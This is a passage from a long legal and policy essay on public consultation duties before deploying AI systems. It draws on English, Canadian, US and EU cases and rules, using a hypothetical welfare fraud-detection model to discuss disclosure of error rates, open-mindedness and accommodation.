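In *Clifford v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2025), the High Court held that fairness required the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to disclose that saving money was a reason for its proposed changes. Mr Justice Calver found from internal papers that savings were at least as important to the DWP as getting people into work. Officials planned to give priority to the changes that saved most. They also compressed the timetable so that the government could count the savings in its autumn budget, though some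 of them warned that this would breach the Gunning principles. The official forecaster later expected the final package to get about 10,000 more people into work by 2028–29 and to save an average of £1 billion a year. The Easy Read section on why the DWP wanted the changes did not mention savings.

The DWP's lawyers argued that none of the responses showed any misunderstanding. Calver thought this was factually wrong. He also thought the reasoning was flawed, because people who wrongly believe a proposal will help them may see no need to reply, so their misunderstanding goes unnoticed. Few responses to a consultation on an AI tool are therefore poor evidence that people are content with it, particularly if the agency has described the tool as a way of "targeting support".

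Calver declared the consultation unlawful, and said that the misleading description, the hidden motive and the period of less than eight weeks would each have been enough alone. But Ellen Clifford, the disability campaigner who brought the case, lost one argument that is very important for AI. She said the DWP should have published figures on how many people would lose money, how many would find work, and how disabled people would fare. The DWP had not produced these figures, and it had rough financial estimates for only one of the many possible combinations of its options. Calver accepted that a slower timetable would have allowed better evidence, but held that a body consulting at the formative stage need only explain its proposal and the reasons for it.

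On that reasoning, an English agency may not have to disclose error rates that it has not measured, which gives it a reason to consult before testing. Equality law reduces the problem, since the police in *Bridges* broke the law by failing to check their facial recognition software for bias. But that duty applies to the decision, so an agency could meet it by testing after the consultation closed, too late for the people consulted to comment on the results. In *Clyde River*, by contrast, the court treated the companies' inability to answer basic questions as a flaw in the consultation.

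### Environmental assessment and its limits

When information is missing, environmental law requires someone to produce it. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, applies to projects that the federal government builds, funds or approves. If a project may significantly affect the environment, the agency must prepare an environmental impact statement. According to Bloomberg Law's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* (2025), the statement must identify the reasonably foreseeable significant effects and any technically and economically feasible alternatives. Agencies traditionally published a draft, took comments and replied to them in the final version, but rule changes in 2026 weakened that step. More than 100 countries have adopted some form of environmental assessment.

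NEPA does not require the agency to act on what it learns. In the 1980s the US Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort in Washington State's Methow Valley. Its own study found that the development could harm air quality and a large herd of mule deer. An appeals court ruled that the Service needed a full plan for limiting the damage before issuing the permit. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Stevens wrote that the Act "does not mandate particular results, but simply prescribes the necessary process". The Service could have decided that the skiing was worth the loss of the entire herd, provided it had studied and disclosed that loss.

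Stevens thought the Act still served a purpose, because an agency that has to look at the consequences early is less likely to discover them after it has spent the money. Publishing the study also informs others who have power, such as the county and state authorities that controlled the private land around Sandy Butte. Disputes over the resort continued for years, and it was never built.

For a long time, opponents of a project could also look for a gap in the impact statement and ask a court to set the approval aside until the agency filled it. The Supreme Court made this much harder in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), which concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal board that approved the railway had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court had still set the approval aside, partly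 because it found that the board had not properly studied the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. It held that courts owe agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases, and that the board did not have to consider the effects of projects separate from the railway in time or place, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion called the Act a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) reports. *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, adds that an approval can sometimes stay in force while the agency repairs a defective statement.

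Kavanaugh complained, with some justification, that a modest law had grown into a serious obstacle to building things. Opponents who cannot argue in court that a project is too harmful will argue that the paperwork is incomplete, and agencies will protect themselves by writing more. Few people living along the railway are likely to have read the 3,600-page impact statement. But the ruling removed much of the pressure from litigation without giving agencies any new duty to avoid harm, so an impact statement now has less influence on the outcome.

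A duty to disclose doesn't require anyone to change a decision. If the welfare department's only duty were to publish an assessment, it could report that its model wrongly flags disabled claimants twice as often as others and still use it. Any limit would have to come from other law, such as equality law or the statute that entitles people to benefits. Even the English consultation cases, which concern fairness, had modest results. Ms Moseley won a declaration that Haringey had acted unlawfully, but the court refused to order a new consultation because the scheme had been running for more than a year and the council wasn't proposing to revise it.

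Public bodies do sometimes change their plans after asking for views, even if they ask badly. Haringey exempted disabled people from the cut, partly because of the consultation responses. The DWP dropped its proposed changes to the criteria on incontinence and social engagement. But neither body had to make these concessions, and each kept the central part of its plan.

### From environmental to algorithmic assessment

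The idea of using impact assessments for AI came partly from this body of law. Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and colleagues (2018) proposed them in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a report for the AI Now Institute, then at New York University. Before acquiring a system, a public agency would announce which automated systems it used or planned to buy, assess their likely effects on different communities, give outside researchers access, and invite public comments. The proposal went further than NEPA by also letting people challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use.

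Two critiques published in 2021 examined how much of the idea would survive in practice. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the law professor Andrew Selbst separated the aim of making companies think about harm early enough to redesign their products from the aim of creating records that regulators can learn from. He was pessimistic about the first, because companies tend to turn legal duties into routines that protect them from liability. He still supported assessments, since even reluctant companies would leave useful records. That is a good argument for regulation, but records that only regulators read don't help affected people respond to a proposal.

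*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins and colleagues, questions the word "impact", because an impact is something assessors choose to measure as a stand-in for the harm people experience. If the assessors choose alone, the organisation answers only for what they decided to count. The welfare department might count payments stopped by mistake and overlook people who give up a valid claim because they fear an investigation. In Clyde River, the Board similarly assessed the danger to whales but left out the right to hunt them. The people affected therefore need a say before the assessment begins, when assessors are choosing what to measure.

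Canada's federal government was one of the first to make such assessments compulsory. Under its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete a questionnaire about a system before using it, and publish the result. The answers produce a score that determines the system's impact level and the safeguards required. A system at the highest level needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Unlike a NEPA statement, the assessment therefore commits the department to further steps if the score is high.

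The questionnaire is much weaker as a source of information for the public. It asks whether the department has a documented process for testing its data for bias, but not what the tests found. Consultation is optional and counts as a measure for reducing risk. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for such measures has its risk score cut by 15 per cent, so consulting people can help to lower the safeguards that protect them, whatever they say. The peer reviews required at the middle and upper levels may provide some of the missing information, since departments must publish a summary of the findings.

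### How participation left Article 27

The European Union came close to adopting a real duty to involve people. Neither the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act nor the position that member states' governments agreed in late 2022 included a fundamental rights assessment. The European Parliament added one in June 2023. Its draft gave representatives of affected people six weeks to respond and named equality bodies, consumer agencies, trade unions and employers among those to involve. It exempted small and medium-sized firms from this duty to involve others. An organisation that could not find a way to reduce the risks it had identified would have had to refrain from using the system.

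Parliament's draft would have given people information and a chance to respond, with a consequence if their response revealed a serious problem. The final text dropped the duties to involve people and to refrain from deployment, leaving participation only in a non-binding recital. The Act kept a version of the information requirement, but most of that information does not go to the public.

Article 27 requires an organisation to describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the risks to them, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if things go wrong. It need not discuss alternatives. It sends the results to a regulator. Public authorities must also put a summary in an EU database, but banks and insurers need not. The Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to tell their customers how accurate the systems are, including,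 where appropriate, how well they perform for particular groups. A welfare department may well have the figures its claimants would most like to see, but the Act does not require it to share them with claimants.

Article 27 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for the relevant high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation also lets organisations reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment, and calls on the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire to simplify the work. The questionnaire cannot create a duty to consult, but it could include questions about whom organisations involved and what they changed as a result.

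Under the amended rules, if a vendor sells one copy of a high-risk system before the deadline, later copies get a grace period as long as the design stays the same. The 2024 Act set August 2030 as the final date for systems meant for public authorities. A European welfare department that bought an existing fraud model in 2028 could argue that it owed no assessment until August 2030.

### What the claimants would need to see

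*Clifford* suggests that the welfare department should publish its real purpose before it consults. If the business case depends on saving £40 million a year, claimants should know that, because the department will be tempted to flag more people whenever savings fall short. *Moseley* suggests that the department should publish the alternatives and its reasons for rejecting them. Claimants also need to know what happens after they are flagged, including how long an investigator can hold back their money.

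Error rates are harder to present fairly. Suppose the department tests the model on 10,000 old claims that it has checked thoroughly, of which 200 are fraudulent. The model flags 500 claims, of which 120 are fraudulent and 380 are honest. The vendor could truthfully advertise this as 95 per cent accuracy, since the model classified 9,540 claims correctly. But a program that never flagged anyone would score 98 per cent. Claimants would learn much more from being told that 76 of every 100 people flagged are honest, and that the model would wrongly flag about 7,600 households if the department ran it on all 200,000.

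They would also need the figures broken down by group. In this invented test, disabled people make up a fifth of the honest claimants but receive more than a third of the wrong flags.

| Honest claimants in the test | Number | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 1,960 | 140 | 7.1% |
| Not disabled | 7,840 | 240 | 3.1% |
| All | 9,800 | 380 | 3.9% |

To judge these error rates, the people consulted need to see them alongside those of the alternatives, including the current system. If investigators now choose claims by hand and 90 of every 100 they pick are honest, the model would spare some people a needless check. Disabled claimants might still be worse off than they are now, and only a breakdown of the current system's mistakes by disability would show that.

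The department should also explain how it chose the test claims. If they all came from past investigations, and investigators used to concentrate on migrants, the test would repeat that pattern and could make the model look better than it is. A random sample avoids this problem but includes few claims from small groups. If the sample includes 400 Indigenous claimants, the department should disclose that a measured rate of 5 per cent could easily reflect a true rate between 3 and 7 per cent.

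Most claimants would want all this in a two-page letter, with translations and an Easy Read version that mentions the money. Their organisations would want the full test report and, as the Inuit did, funding to have someone check it. The department could fund one independent expert for all the groups, which would cost little compared with a national contract.

The department may not have any results to publish this early. It could run the silent test described earlier and consult on the findings. If it has to choose a vendor first, it can publish other customers' results, admit what it doesn't know, and promise to consult again once it has its own figures. *Clifford* suggests that an English court would accept less than this, but a claimant who cannot find out how often the model is wrong can say very little about whether the department should buy it.

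### Trade secrets and fraudsters

Vendors may object that disclosure would hand their work to competitors. Public bodies withhold information too, and withheld documents are part of the dispute over the Wonder Valley data centre. But the fraud model's purpose, the alternatives to it and the rules on withholding money are the department's own information. Competitors can't learn how the model works from its error rate, though publishing the rate may embarrass the vendor. Some software licences forbid customers to publish performance tests, but the department can refuse that term before it signs. For this reason, Reisman and colleagues wanted agencies to insist that vendors waive secrecy over testing and validation.

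The objection is stronger for the model's code, its internal weights and the exact score that triggers a flag. English law makes some allowance for this, because Calver lists a good reason for non-disclosure among the factors for judging whether it makes a consultation unfair. But courts do not simply accept the reason offered. In *R (Eisai) v NICE* (2008), England's medicines adviser, NICE, had used a spreadsheet model to judge whether an Alzheimer's drug was worth its cost. A drug company wanted a working copy, but NICE had supplied a read-only version. The Court of Appeal held that fairness required the working version, because the company could not properly test the model's reliability without changing the inputs. It was not persuaded by NICE's arguments about confidentiality and delay.

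The Eisai ruling supports giving someone who can test a fraud model access to it. It does not mean that every claimant is entitled to a copy, because Eisai was a company with its own analysts. An expert chosen by claimants' groups could sign a confidentiality agreement, run the model on altered claims, and publish conclusions without publishing the code. Under Canada's directive, the state keeps a similar right to test proprietary systems and to let outside auditors examine them. But claimants would have to trust the expert, who might be unable to explain a finding without revealing confidential information.

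The department has a better reason of its own for secrecy: fraudsters could learn how to avoid being flagged. The Dutch government made this argument when it refused to publish the risk model or indicators for SyRI, a system that combined official records to find people at risk of committing benefit or tax fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked or whether it discriminated.

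That ruling was about privacy, and it leaves room for some secrecy. A department could reasonably keep secret the exact threshold and any indicators that are easy to fake. It has much less reason to hide that the model uses a claimant's age, address or hospital records, since people can't easily change those to escape a check and may have strong views about whether officials should use them.

Sometimes a vendor will refuse even confidential testing. US federal judge Stephen Smith considered a similar problem in 2017, when Houston teachers challenged a school district that rated them with a company's secret formula and could dismiss them over the scores. He allowed their due process claim to go ahead because they had no way to check whether their scores were right. He thought the proper remedy in such a case was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". Likewise, the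 vendor of a fraud model can keep its secrets, and the department can buy a different model or continue choosing claims by hand.

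## Keeping an open mind about the outcome

Consultation also requires openness, meaning that decision-makers are willing to reach a different decision because of what they hear. Even if claimants get the right figures in good time, the consultation is not open if officials will buy the fraud model whatever anyone says.

Decision-makers can favour an outcome at the start and still keep an open mind. A minister who has promised to modernise the benefits system will favour a tool that seems to do so, and English courts allow this preference, which they call predisposition. The courts do not allow predetermination, meaning a closed mind, but they rarely have direct evidence of it.

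### A decision taken twice in the West Midlands

In England and Wales, elected police and crime commissioners oversee most police forces. In November 2023 the Mayor of the West Midlands asked the Home Secretary to transfer the local commissioner's powers to him, and on 6 December the Home Secretary agreed. Two days later the commissioner's solicitors pointed out that officials had overlooked a new legal requirement to consult the public first. The Home Office ran a consultation from 20 December to 31 January and received 7,103 responses. On 6 February the Home Secretary again decided to transfer the powers, in time for the mayoral election in May.

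The commissioner argued that the second decision was a foregone conclusion. The Home Secretary had never formally withdrawn the first one. Officials had described his options as ways of "delivering" the transfer, and had mentioned the "need to demonstrate" that they had properly considered the responses. Their first timetable had no step at which he might decide against the transfer. While the consultation was still open, the Home Office circulated a draft of the order that would carry it out.

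Mr Justice Swift rejected this argument in the High Court case *Police and Crime Commissioner for the West Midlands* (2024). He looked for "clear pointers" that the Home Secretary would not consider the question on its merits, and held that political predisposition was not enough. He saw nothing wrong with officials looking for a way to achieve the minister's aim before the election, and treated the draft order as preparation for one possible outcome. Officials had begun analysing responses as they arrived, which he took as evidence that the consultation was genuine.

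Swift admitted that he had little evidence of the Home Secretary's own state of mind. Both sides asked him to infer it from papers that civil servants had written, and he found neither side's approach entirely satisfactory.

The commissioner won anyway on the second Gunning principle, because the consultation document never explained why the Home Secretary thought the transfer met the statutory conditions, such as improving local people's well-being. The Court of Appeal refused the government permission to appeal in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Police and Crime Commissioner* (2024), so it did not need to rule on the commissioner's complaint about a closed mind.

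A high bar for proving predetermination makes sense for elected politicians, who could hardly consult on their own policies if having a policy disqualified them. But in this case a minister announced a decision, found out that he should have consulted, and reached the same decision two months later, and the court still did not find predetermination. Few challengers will have better evidence. People challenging an AI rollout in England would usually do better to attack the consultation document, because a judge can assess it directly.

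### Note-takers on the Trans Mountain pipeline

Canadian courts look more closely at how officials respond during consultation, which makes a closed mind easier to detect. The Federal Court of Appeal has twice judged the same project on this basis.

The Trans Mountain pipeline carries oil about 1,150 kilometres from Edmonton, Alberta, to the coast near Vancouver. Its owner wanted to nearly triple its capacity, to 890,000 barrels a day, which would raise the number of tankers loading at the terminal from about five a month to 34. The National Energy Board reviewed the plan and recommended approval in May 2016. Federal officials then met Indigenous groups to discuss their remaining concerns, and on 29 November the cabinet approved the expansion.

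In *Tsleil-Waututh Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2018), the Federal Court of Appeal quashed the approval because the Board had wrongly left the extra tanker traffic out of its review and because the final round of talks was flawed. Justice Dawson accepted that Canada had acted in good faith, designed a reasonable process and offered the First Nations funding, and that ministers had been willing to meet them. She found fault with how officials conducted the talks.

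Crown officials acted essentially as "note-takers". The Coldwater Indian Band feared for the aquifer that supplies its drinking water and strongly preferred a different route, the West Alternative. At a meeting in October 2016, officials conceded that nobody had fully explored the aquifer. They said the Crown would do no analysis of its own but would take Coldwater's concerns back to the decision-makers. Coldwater asked what the point of consultation was if it produced only a summary for the cabinet. Dawson held that Canada had to send someone "empowered to do more than take notes", who could give a meaningful answer at some point.

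Officials also refused to depart from the Board's findings. The Tsleil-Waututh Nation's main community is about three kilometres across the water from the terminal. Six independent experts contributed to the Nation's own assessment, which concluded that oil spills would become more likely. The Board disagreed. When the Nation asked whether Canada shared the Board's view, officials could not answer because they had not brought their risk experts, and they said they would rely on the Board's report. Dawson accepted that a government can use a regulator's process to meet some or all of its duty to consult, but said it can't rely "unwaveringly" on the regulator's findings when people raise real concerns about them.

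Some of the closed-mindedness came from a legal mistake. Officials believed that the cabinet could not add conditions to the Board's list, although the same court had explained in June 2016, in a case about another pipeline, that it could. They repeated the mistake in a letter to the Stó:lō, another of the Indigenous groups, on 28 November, the day before the approval. As a result, they ruled out one of the most useful responses they could have offered throughout the final round.

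Canada was also late in telling each group how seriously it thought the project would affect them. It sent out this assessment in the first week of November, after its last meetings with four of the six Indigenous applicants, and gave the groups two weeks to comment. Upper Nicola, one of the other two applicants, asked for more time and got two extra days.

Most of the evidence for these findings came from Canada's own notes of the meetings, which it had sent to each group for correction, and nobody disputed their accuracy. The court did not have to work out what ministers privately intended.

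### What changed in the second round

The court thought Canada could repair the consultation through a "brief and efficient" process. Talks resumed in October 2018, and the cabinet approved the expansion again on 18 June 2019. By then Canada owned the pipeline company. Four First Nations or First Nations groups challenged the new approval, and a different panel of the Federal Court of Appeal dismissed their case in *Coldwater Indian Band v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2020).

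| First round, 2016 | Second round, 2018–19 |
|---|---|
| Officials recorded concerns and passed them on | Senior officials led teams with a mandate to discuss and agree changes, and a former Supreme Court judge, Frank Iacobucci, oversaw the talks |
| Officials treated the Board's findings as fixed | The Board held a new hearing, and Canada accepted that the findings did not limit what it could offer |
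| Officials thought the cabinet could not add conditions | The cabinet amended the Board's conditions |
| Coldwater would have had to prove that another route was better | The company had to show that its route was the best one and study the West Alternative |
| Canada made vague promises about future protection from spills | Canada announced new programmes, including ones on marine safety equipment, quieter vessels and habitat restoration |

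The judges called the second round "anything but a rubber-stamping exercise". They also collected the signs of meaningful consultation that earlier cases had mentioned:

- People get more than a chance to blow off steam.
- The Crown acts in good faith and has an open mind about accommodation.
- The dialogue goes both ways and is more than an exchange of information.
- It leads to "demonstrably serious consideration of accommodation".
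- The Crown grapples with people's real concerns.

For deep consultation, the court added the chance to make submissions, a formal role in the decision and written reasons, all listed in *Haida Nation*, as well as dispute resolution such as mediation. It stressed that these were only indicators, and that the underlying question was what the honour of the Crown and reconciliation required. Several are hard to check, because two observers could easily disagree about whether an official had grappled with a concern. Written reasons and the authority given to an official are easier to check.

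The judges warned against requiring perfect consultation. They reasoned that a group could always point to something left undone, so the project would never go ahead. That would amount to a veto, which the duty to consult does not give Indigenous peoples under Canadian law. They added that groups may oppose a project without compromise but may not use the consultation to stall until time runs out.

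The 2020 ruling is weaker evidence of openness than it may seem, because the court deferred to the cabinet's view of the facts and asked only whether the cabinet could reasonably conclude that it had fixed the faults identified in 2018. But the judges said they would have reached the same result under a stricter test.

### Whether the second round could have ended in refusal

All four applicants argued that Canada had not kept an open mind, because it owned the company whose project it was judging. The court had refused to let this argument go to a full hearing. It reasoned that the cabinet did not itself own the pipeline, that the statute gave the cabinet the decision whoever the owner was, and that nobody had produced evidence that ownership had determined the result. It also held that politicians' public statements in favour of the project did not amount to disqualifying bias.

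The distinction between the cabinet and the government is legally sound but won't reassure many people, since the ministers who made the decision belonged to the government that had bought the pipeline. The point about evidence is more convincing. Ownership gave Canada a motive to approve the expansion, but a motive doesn't show that ministers ignored everything else.

The critics still have a good argument that the talks were about the project's terms. Canada's teams had a mandate to discuss and agree on accommodations, and they achieved better conditions. In June 2019 Coldwater wrote that the cabinet could not approve the project until a study showed there was a safe route through its valley. The judges noted that Coldwater had earlier preferred the West Alternative and had raised doubts about it only when the company became willing to consider it. They treated Coldwater's new position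 as an attempt at a veto. But an honest study could also find that there may be no safe route, and a consultation that rules out that finding is open only about how to build the pipeline.

On the other side, the law allowed the cabinet to reject the pipeline. Canada had invited 129 Indigenous groups to take part in the consultation, and more than 120 of them supported the project or did not oppose it. By June 2019, 43 had signed agreements to share in its benefits. Some may have signed because they expected the pipeline to go ahead anyway, but these numbers still gave the cabinet a genuine reason to approve it.

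The amended conditions show that Canada was willing to change the terms, but not that it was willing to refuse the project. It seems unlikely that four dissenting applicants could have persuaded it to abandon a pipeline it had just bought. Some consultations on AI have the same limit, with participants able to influence how a system is deployed but not whether it is deployed.

### Facial recognition in England and Wales

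Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist. On 4 December 2025 the UK government opened a ten-week consultation on rules for its use, set out in the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025). Ten police forces had already used live facial recognition. Police were also running more than 25,000 searches a month on a national database to identify people in recorded images.

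The Home Office asked which technologies and organisations the new law should cover, when police should be allowed to use them, and who should authorise and oversee their use. But it treated the growth of facial recognition as settled. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, wrote in the foreword that use "at significantly greater scale" required a more specific legal framework. Respondents who wanted less facial recognition could argue for tight limits, but the government had designed the framework to support more of it.

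Police use grew around the same time. A pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, ran from October 2025 to March 2026, throughout the consultation. The campaign group Liberty said in its response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, that in the year the consultation began, live facial recognition had spread to more forces and the Metropolitan Police had doubled its deployments. Another campaign group, Big Brother Watch, cited government plans to "ramp up" police use in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026). Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* asked the Home Office to halt its rollout until better protections were in place.

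The Home Office did not halt it. It had promised a response within 12 weeks but published it on 4 November 2026, almost 38 weeks after the consultation closed. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a new watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules, and police will be allowed to use only technology that has passed independent bias tests. The announcement also mentioned an £11 million investment to triple the number of facial recognition vans, without saying when the government decided on it. Later that month, Big Brother Watch (2026) reported that 100 Metropolitan Police officers were trialling handheld facial recognition on London's streets.

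The oversight body and bias testing could matter a great deal, but they are not strong evidence of an open mind, because the Home Office had already proposed them in its consultation paper. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) reports public support for specific legislation and differing views about its form.

The government has a reasonable defence. It was consulting on rules for a technology police were already using, and it considered existing laws sufficient to make that use lawful. A pause would also have had a downside, since the Metropolitan Police attributed 962 arrests to live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. Judging by the West Midlands ruling, a court would probably not infer predetermination from the government's enthusiasm.

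Expanding a system during a consultation still changes what the consultation is about. Police forces acquire equipment and trained officers, and the results become arguments for keeping them. The November announcement cited the Croydon pilot's 173 arrests and a 10.5 per cent fall in crime in the area. Without a comparison with similar areas that had no cameras, that fall is weak evidence of the cameras' effect.

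By contrast, the Scottish government intends to ensure that police use of facial recognition is lawful before any deployments start, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026). That order would make it much easier to decide against the technology, though Scottish ministers could still have a closed mind about the outcome.

### The preferred option on AI and copyright

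In December 2024 the UK government consulted on whether AI companies should be able to train models on copyrighted works without permission. It set out four options and said it preferred an exception that would let developers copy works they could lawfully access unless the owner had opted out. The other options were to leave the law unchanged, to require licences in all cases, or to create a broad exception with no opt-out.

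About 11,500 people and organisations responded. In a December 2025 progress statement, the government reported that 88 per cent of those who used its online form wanted licences in all cases, while 3 per cent supported its preferred option. In March 2026 it announced that it no longer had a preferred option, though it had not adopted licensing in all cases either.

This is a good example of predisposition without predetermination, at least in its result. Naming the preference gave people something definite to attack, as the Watford judge had suggested it would, and the options included leaving the law as it was. But ministers also faced pressure from outside the consultation. Well-known musicians and authors campaigned against the plan, and the House of Lords repeatedly voted against the government on transparency for copyright owners. The government may have had an open mind from the start,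 or its opponents may have forced it to reconsider. Benefit claimants who object to a fraud model are unlikely to have such prominent allies, so they depend much more on officials' willingness to listen.

### Signs of a closed mind in an AI rollout

These cases suggest several signs that the welfare department's claimants could look for. Each could have an innocent explanation, which claimants should ask about before going to court.

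| Sign | In the welfare department | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The terms of reference exclude "no" | Officials ask how the model should flag claims, but not whether to use one | The department consulted properly on that question earlier |
| The contract leaves no way out | The department owes the supplier full fees even if it rejects the model | A break clause lets it leave cheaply after the consultation |
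| Staff cannot agree changes | Every answer is a promise to pass the concern on | Someone with authority attends a later meeting and replies |
| Someone else's findings are final | Officials answer doubts about accuracy by citing the vendor's tests | They have examined the criticism and can explain why they reject it |
| Officials cite limits that do not exist | They say the score that triggers a flag cannot be changed, although the contract allows it | The limit is real, and they can show the clause |
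| The department discloses its own assessment late | It publishes the expected effects on disabled people after the last meeting | The results are new, and it holds another meeting |
| The timetable has no way to stop | Staff training begins the day after the consultation closes | Officials are preparing for one possible outcome |

Some of these signs carry more weight than others. The West Midlands commissioner relied mainly on planning documents, including a timetable that initially left no room to stop the project, and lost that part of the case. The First Nations won in 2018 after showing that Canada's staff could not agree to changes, treated the Board's findings as final, cited a limit that did not exist and disclosed Canada's assessment late. The legal duties were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that claimants should gather evidence of how officials respond in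 meetings. Agreed minutes would help, and the department could send its notes to claimants' groups for correction, as Canada did, even though the notes might later be used against it.

Authority may be the hardest problem in consultations about AI. The person who meets claimants is likely to be a policy official, while the procurement team controls the contract and only the vendor's engineers can change the model. If the policy official can't answer for the others, the meeting will produce only a record of what was said. The department could send a manager with the power to postpone the purchase, and bring a vendor engineer to answer technical questions. It doesn't need to agree to anything at the meeting, but it should say who will reply and by when.

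Lawyers can also teach an agency to appear open-minded. In the West Midlands case, officials revised their timetable within three days to say that the order would go ahead "subject to agreeing to proceed". They may have been correcting an oversight or thinking about how the document would look in court. The phrase was easy to add, so it is poor evidence of whether they had an open mind.

A commitment that would be embarrassing to break is better evidence of an open mind. Before it consults, the department could publish the findings that would make it abandon the purchase, such as a test showing that the model wrongly flags disabled claimants more often than investigators do now. Claimants could argue that the threshold is too lenient or ignores something important, and the department would have to answer them. If the model then failed the test and the department bought it anyway, everyone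 could see that it had not kept an open mind.

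## Changing the plan in response to what people say

Most consultation duties allow an official to listen with an open mind, understand every objection and still buy a fraud-detection model exactly as planned. Canadian law sometimes also requires accommodation, which means changing the plan or attaching conditions to it.

### From listening to changing

In *Haida Nation*, the logging case, the Supreme Court of Canada explained accommodation by saying that consultation may oblige the Crown to change its proposal because of what it learns. Chief Justice McLachlin drew on a New Zealand government guide to consulting Māori, under which officials test their proposals, stay willing to amend them, and give people feedback both during the process and after the decision.

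If the consultation suggests that the plan should change, the Crown may owe a duty to accommodate. Where the claim is strong and the plan could do significant harm, the Crown may have to avoid irreparable damage, or minimize the damage, until the parties settle the claim. The Court thought the Crown might owe the Haida significant accommodation, but it didn't say what that would involve because the province had not yet consulted them.

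The Court quoted a dictionary that defines "accommodate" as "adapt, harmonize, reconcile", and concluded that the process involves give and take but that Indigenous groups have no veto while their claim is unproven. The Crown must make a good-faith effort to understand people's concerns and "move to address them", but it may bargain hard and has no duty to agree. It must balance those concerns reasonably against the likely effect of its decision and the interests of the rest of society.

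Judges mostly review whether the process was reasonable, but accommodation is about the outcome, so a government that consults carefully and changes little can still satisfy the court. This happened in cases involving two First Nations.

### A mine road and a pipeline

In the 1990s the company Redfern wanted to reopen the Tulsequah Chief mine in north-western British Columbia and build a 160-kilometre road to it across land claimed by the Taku River Tlingit First Nation. The First Nation sat on the committee that reviewed the project and received funding to take part. It wanted the province to withhold approval until there was a land-use plan for the wider area.

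The review lasted three and a half years, and the First Nation influenced it. Officials commissioned a study of traditional land use from a consultant the First Nation accepted, and paid for an addendum when the First Nation was still dissatisfied. But the review ended hastily. On 26 February 1998 officials announced that consultation must finish by 4 March. Committee members received the last 18 pages of the final report on 3 March, the day they were told to sign off on it. The First Nation wrote a dissenting report, and ministers approved the project on 19 March.

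Two lower courts sided with the First Nation, but the Supreme Court of Canada reversed them in *Taku River Tlingit First Nation v. British Columbia (Project Assessment Director)* (2004). The Court agreed that the First Nation was entitled to accommodation but held that it had received enough. Redfern had to collect more baseline information before it could get permits, and the findings might change the road's route. The committee also recommended controls on access and a joint body to manage the road with the First Nation. The First Nation had taken part throughout and would be consulted again on the permits, whereas the Haida had been offered a say only at a later stage.

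The accommodation was more limited in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Chippewas of the Thames First Nation v. Enbridge Pipelines Inc* (2017). Enbridge's Line 9 pipeline has crossed the First Nation's traditional territory in Ontario since 1976. In 2012 the company asked to reverse the flow in a 639-kilometre section, raise capacity from 240,000 to 300,000 barrels a day and carry heavy crude. The Chippewas feared a spill into the Thames River. The National Energy Board gave them funding and an oral hearing, then approved the changes with conditions. Enbridge had to report on its continuing discussions with Indigenous groups, include them in its emergency exercises, and file a plan for engaging with people while the pipeline operated.

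The Chippewas argued that the process had only let them blow off steam, and that the Board had wrongly weighed their constitutional rights against economic interests. The Court unanimously rejected both arguments. It held that a project cannot be in the public interest if the Crown has failed to consult, but that when the Crown decides how to accommodate Indigenous interests, it may balance them against other interests.

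Two of those conditions amount to a promise of more talks. The emergency exercises could help a great deal after a spill but would not prevent one, and separate conditions dealt with the pipeline's safety. The ruling makes sense only because the Board had found that the risk was low and that nearly all the construction would be on land Enbridge already used. An agency that rates its own AI system as low-risk could likewise justify changing almost nothing. Claimants who want a real change therefore need to challenge the risk assessment, which takes money and access to the system.

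### Weaker duties, and why reasons matter

Elsewhere the duty is usually weaker. Article 6(8) of the Aarhus Convention requires authorities to take "due account" of the outcome of public participation in their decisions. The convention's compliance committee has said that authorities need not accept every comment, since comments often conflict, but must seriously consider them all. The fourth Gunning principle similarly requires authorities to consider responses conscientiously. Neither rule includes a duty like Canada's to try to address people's concerns, and an authority can comply with either one without changing its proposal.

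All three duties depend on what decision-makers were thinking, which outsiders can't see, but outsiders can check written reasons. In the Line 9 case, the Court said that giving reasons lets Indigenous groups determine whether the Board considered and addressed their concerns, shows respect, and encourages better decisions. The Board did not have to follow a formula, but it had to explain how it had dealt with the concerns. In Line 9, it named the rights the Chippewas claimed and assessed the risk to each, whereas its report on Clyde River never mentioned the Inuit's treaty right to hunt.

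The Aarhus Convention requires authorities to publish the reasons for their decisions, but English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons. This can make the fourth Gunning principle, that decision-makers must conscientiously take consultation responses into account, harder to enforce.

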